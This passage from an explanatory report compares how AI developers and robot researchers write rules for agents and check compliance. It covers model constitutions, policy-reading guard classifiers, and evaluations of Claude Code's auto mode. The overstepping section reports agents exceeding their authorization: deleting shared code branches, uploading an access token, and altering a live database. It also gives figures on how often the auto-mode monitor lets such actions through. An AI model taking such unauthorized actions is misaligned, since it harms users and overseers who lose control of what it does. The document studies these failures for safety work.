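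The constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 relies more on the model's judgment. If the operator's prompt doesn't address a case, Claude should lean toward helping within the spirit of the prompt. In long autonomous tasks, it should be especially careful about destructive steps, because pausing for confirmation is most likely to be worth the delay just before one. For the merge, this means Claude should follow the purpose of its instructions in most of the work but interpret them cautiously when it comes to the deletion. Anthropic can also issue more specific guidelines, on topics such as medical advice or connections to other software, but these should never conflict with the constitution.

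Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its in-house models on September 14, 2026 (Gibson, 2026, *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code*). Under the draft, a model must fail a task rather than work around the rules, so the agent would report that it couldn't complete the merge. This suits an operator who would rather have an unfinished job than a broken rule. But the model still has to interpret the rule to tell what counts as a workaround. Hiding the spare record might respect or evade the ban on deletion, depending on why the operator imposed it. Nobody can yet measure how well the approach works, because Microsoft had not used the draft in training when it published it.

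The other two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, concede that their models don't always behave as the documents describe. Constantin (2026) reports OpenAI's admission about the new edition in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, and Anthropic makes a similar one in its constitution. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models from six developers on more than 100 statements from the developers' own documents and found gaps in compliance of up to 20%. Each developer's own models judged the answers, which makes the test easier to pass because a model and a judge from the same company may misread a rule in the same way. OpenAI has since built its own test suite, which *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents as a way to measure how well models follow its document.

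### Classifiers that read the operator's policy

Operators can also have a separate model, often called a guard, check what an agent writes or does. Older guards sort content into a fixed list of harms, so an operator who wants to ban something else has the same difficulty as with mulch and a terrain classifier. Newer guards take the operator's policy as an input, so the operator can add a category by writing a paragraph. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in October 2025, reasons about how a written policy applies to a piece of content and gives a verdict.

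The guard may not use that paragraph. *SingGuard* (2026) attributes this to a shortcut in training, where guards learn to map surface features of the content directly to a fixed label. If every training message containing a home address is labeled "unsafe", the guard can predict the label without using the policy, just as a robot can choose the right task without using the instruction when each training scene has only one task. A new policy in the prompt may then leave the verdict unchanged.

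*SingGuard* addresses this by having the guard judge the same content under different policies, with the correct label worked out afresh for each. A message with a home address would violate a privacy policy but not one that bans only insults. The training data also varies the form of the policies, so that the guard can't rely on the order of the rules, the length of the prompt or the titles of the categories. Some examples contain new rules from outside the original list of harms. A final check tests whether each label agrees with the policy in force. PACER's shuffled preferences and synthetic textures served the same two purposes.

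*DynaGuard* (2025) includes a test on policies absent from the guard's training. The policies were instructions from IFEval, a benchmark of writing rules that software can check, such as a minimum number of words. A small language model, Ministral-8B, answered each request, DynaGuard explained any violations it found, and Ministral-8B tried again. Ministral-8B scored 63.8% with this help, and DynaGuard was the only guard in the comparison that could handle the unfamiliar policies.

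The 63.8% includes answers that were right the first time and counts as failures any violations that DynaGuard found but Ministral-8B couldn't repair, so it doesn't measure the guard's own accuracy. The rules are also unusually clear. People can't reasonably disagree about whether an answer has 300 words, for example. A guard that handles new rules like that may still do badly when people can reasonably disagree about how a rule applies, such as whether a merge is a deletion.

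### Overstepping and overblocking

Anthropic keeps an internal log of cases in which its agents took initiative in ways the user hadn't intended. One agent misinterpreted an instruction and deleted branches of code from a shared server. Another uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and a third tried to change a live database. ABC News reported in October 2026 that OpenAI had described agents taking routine instructions as permission to do more than anyone meant, and that the company had no satisfying explanation.

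Auto mode is meant to stop such actions without interrupting the user at every step. It has two stages, and gu-log cites figures from Anthropic's evaluation that show the effect of adding the second.

| Actions tested | Error | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 from real use | Wrongly blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real cases of overstepping | Wrongly allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
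| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Wrongly allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

Adding the second stage removes about 95% of the mistaken blocks, but it also lets through about 11% of the overstepping that the first stage had caught. An agent that takes 1,000 harmless actions would be needlessly blocked about 4 times instead of 85. Many people would accept this trade, since they would probably switch off a tool that interrupted them 85 times. The 17% figure is rough because it comes from only 52 cases, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between 9% and 30%.

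Results are far worse when it is unclear what the user authorized. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports a test that put permitted and forbidden targets side by side. An agent running Claude Sonnet 4.6 took 253 actions. Claude Opus judged each one, and people verified the judgments.

| | Blocked | Allowed | Share blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions that overstepped | 27 | 115 | 19.0% |
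| Actions the user had authorized | 22 | 89 | 19.8% |

Auto mode let through 81% of the actions that overstepped what the user had authorized. More importantly, it blocked forbidden actions no more often than permitted ones, so it did about as well as blocking one action in five at random.

Part of the problem was that the classifier didn't examine every action. The figures in BestHub imply that auto mode blocked actions only among the 160 in the riskiest tier and allowed the other 93, of which 51 overstepped. A better classifier couldn't have caught those 51 without examining them. But even within the riskiest tier, auto mode blocked 30% of the forbidden actions and 32% of the permitted ones.

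The test and Anthropic's evaluation don't contradict each other, because they sample different actions. The test concentrates on actions near the boundary of what is allowed, whereas most of a coding agent's daily actions are clearly allowed and some of its worst errors are clearly prohibited. The test's 81% therefore doesn't estimate how often auto mode fails in daily use. It is better evidence about unforeseen cases, which often lie near the boundary. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* announces that auto mode is standard on several of the company's plans, so many users will depend on it in such cases.

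An operator can make an instruction less ambiguous by naming its targets exactly. For example, "archive records with no orders since 2019" is clearer than "clean up the old records", which leaves the agent to decide which records are old. This works only for ambiguities that the operator notices in advance. For the rest, a backup or a delay before deletions become permanent helps more than rewording the rule, because neither depends on how anyone interprets it.

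### Constitutions for robots

Isaac Asimov's fictional robots obeyed a few abstract laws, and many of the stories are about situations the laws handled badly. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) instead builds rules from the bottom up. A model that handles images and text starts from material such as pictures of real scenes and hospital injury reports, works out what could go wrong and writes rules to prevent it. Summarizing many of these rules produces a constitution, which the robot's language model receives as text.

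Specific rules tend to fail on cases the writer didn't imagine, so the method includes automatic amendment. One version looks for counterfactual situations in which a rule gives the wrong answer, then revises the rule. For example, a rule that bars a robot from moving objects toward a person's face would stop it from helping someone eat, so an amended version might allow the motion when the person has asked for that help. Amendment tends to make constitutions more general. A general rule covers more new objects, but the model has to interpret more to apply it. "Don't put plastic bowls on the stove" is easy to apply but doesn't cover a rubber spatula. "Don't expose things to heat that would damage them" covers the spatula only if the model knows that heat can damage rubber.

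The same work introduced the ASIMOV benchmark, which tests whether models judge the desirability and safety of actions as people do. With the best generated constitution, the models' judgments matched people's 84.3% of the time, more often than with human-written constitutions or none. This result may somewhat overstate how well generated rules work, because generative models helped produce both the rules and the test situations, so the situations are likely to resemble ones the rules already cover. Google DeepMind released an expanded version of the benchmark in September 2025, with video and better coverage of rare situations.

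Judging an action is easier than behaving well, partly because the question already describes the action. A model asked whether to store bleach beside the juice only has to recognize a bad idea, while a robot told to tidy the kitchen has to notice, without being told, that its next motion would put the bleach there. If the robot doesn't represent the bottle as bleach, it won't apply any rule about chemicals to it.

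The robot must then act on the judgment. In the teapot test, π₀.₅ usually ignored the preference about the power strip, even though the prompt included it. A perfect judge that added the same words to the prompt would have changed nothing. The judge could still have stopped the arm, since a veto needs only software that cuts off the motion. In the work on robot constitutions, a robot rejects actions that break its rules. A written constitution is therefore more dependable for preventing an action than for changing how a robot performs it. If an operator wants a robot to handle an unfamiliar vase gently, a veto can only prevent the robot from handling it.
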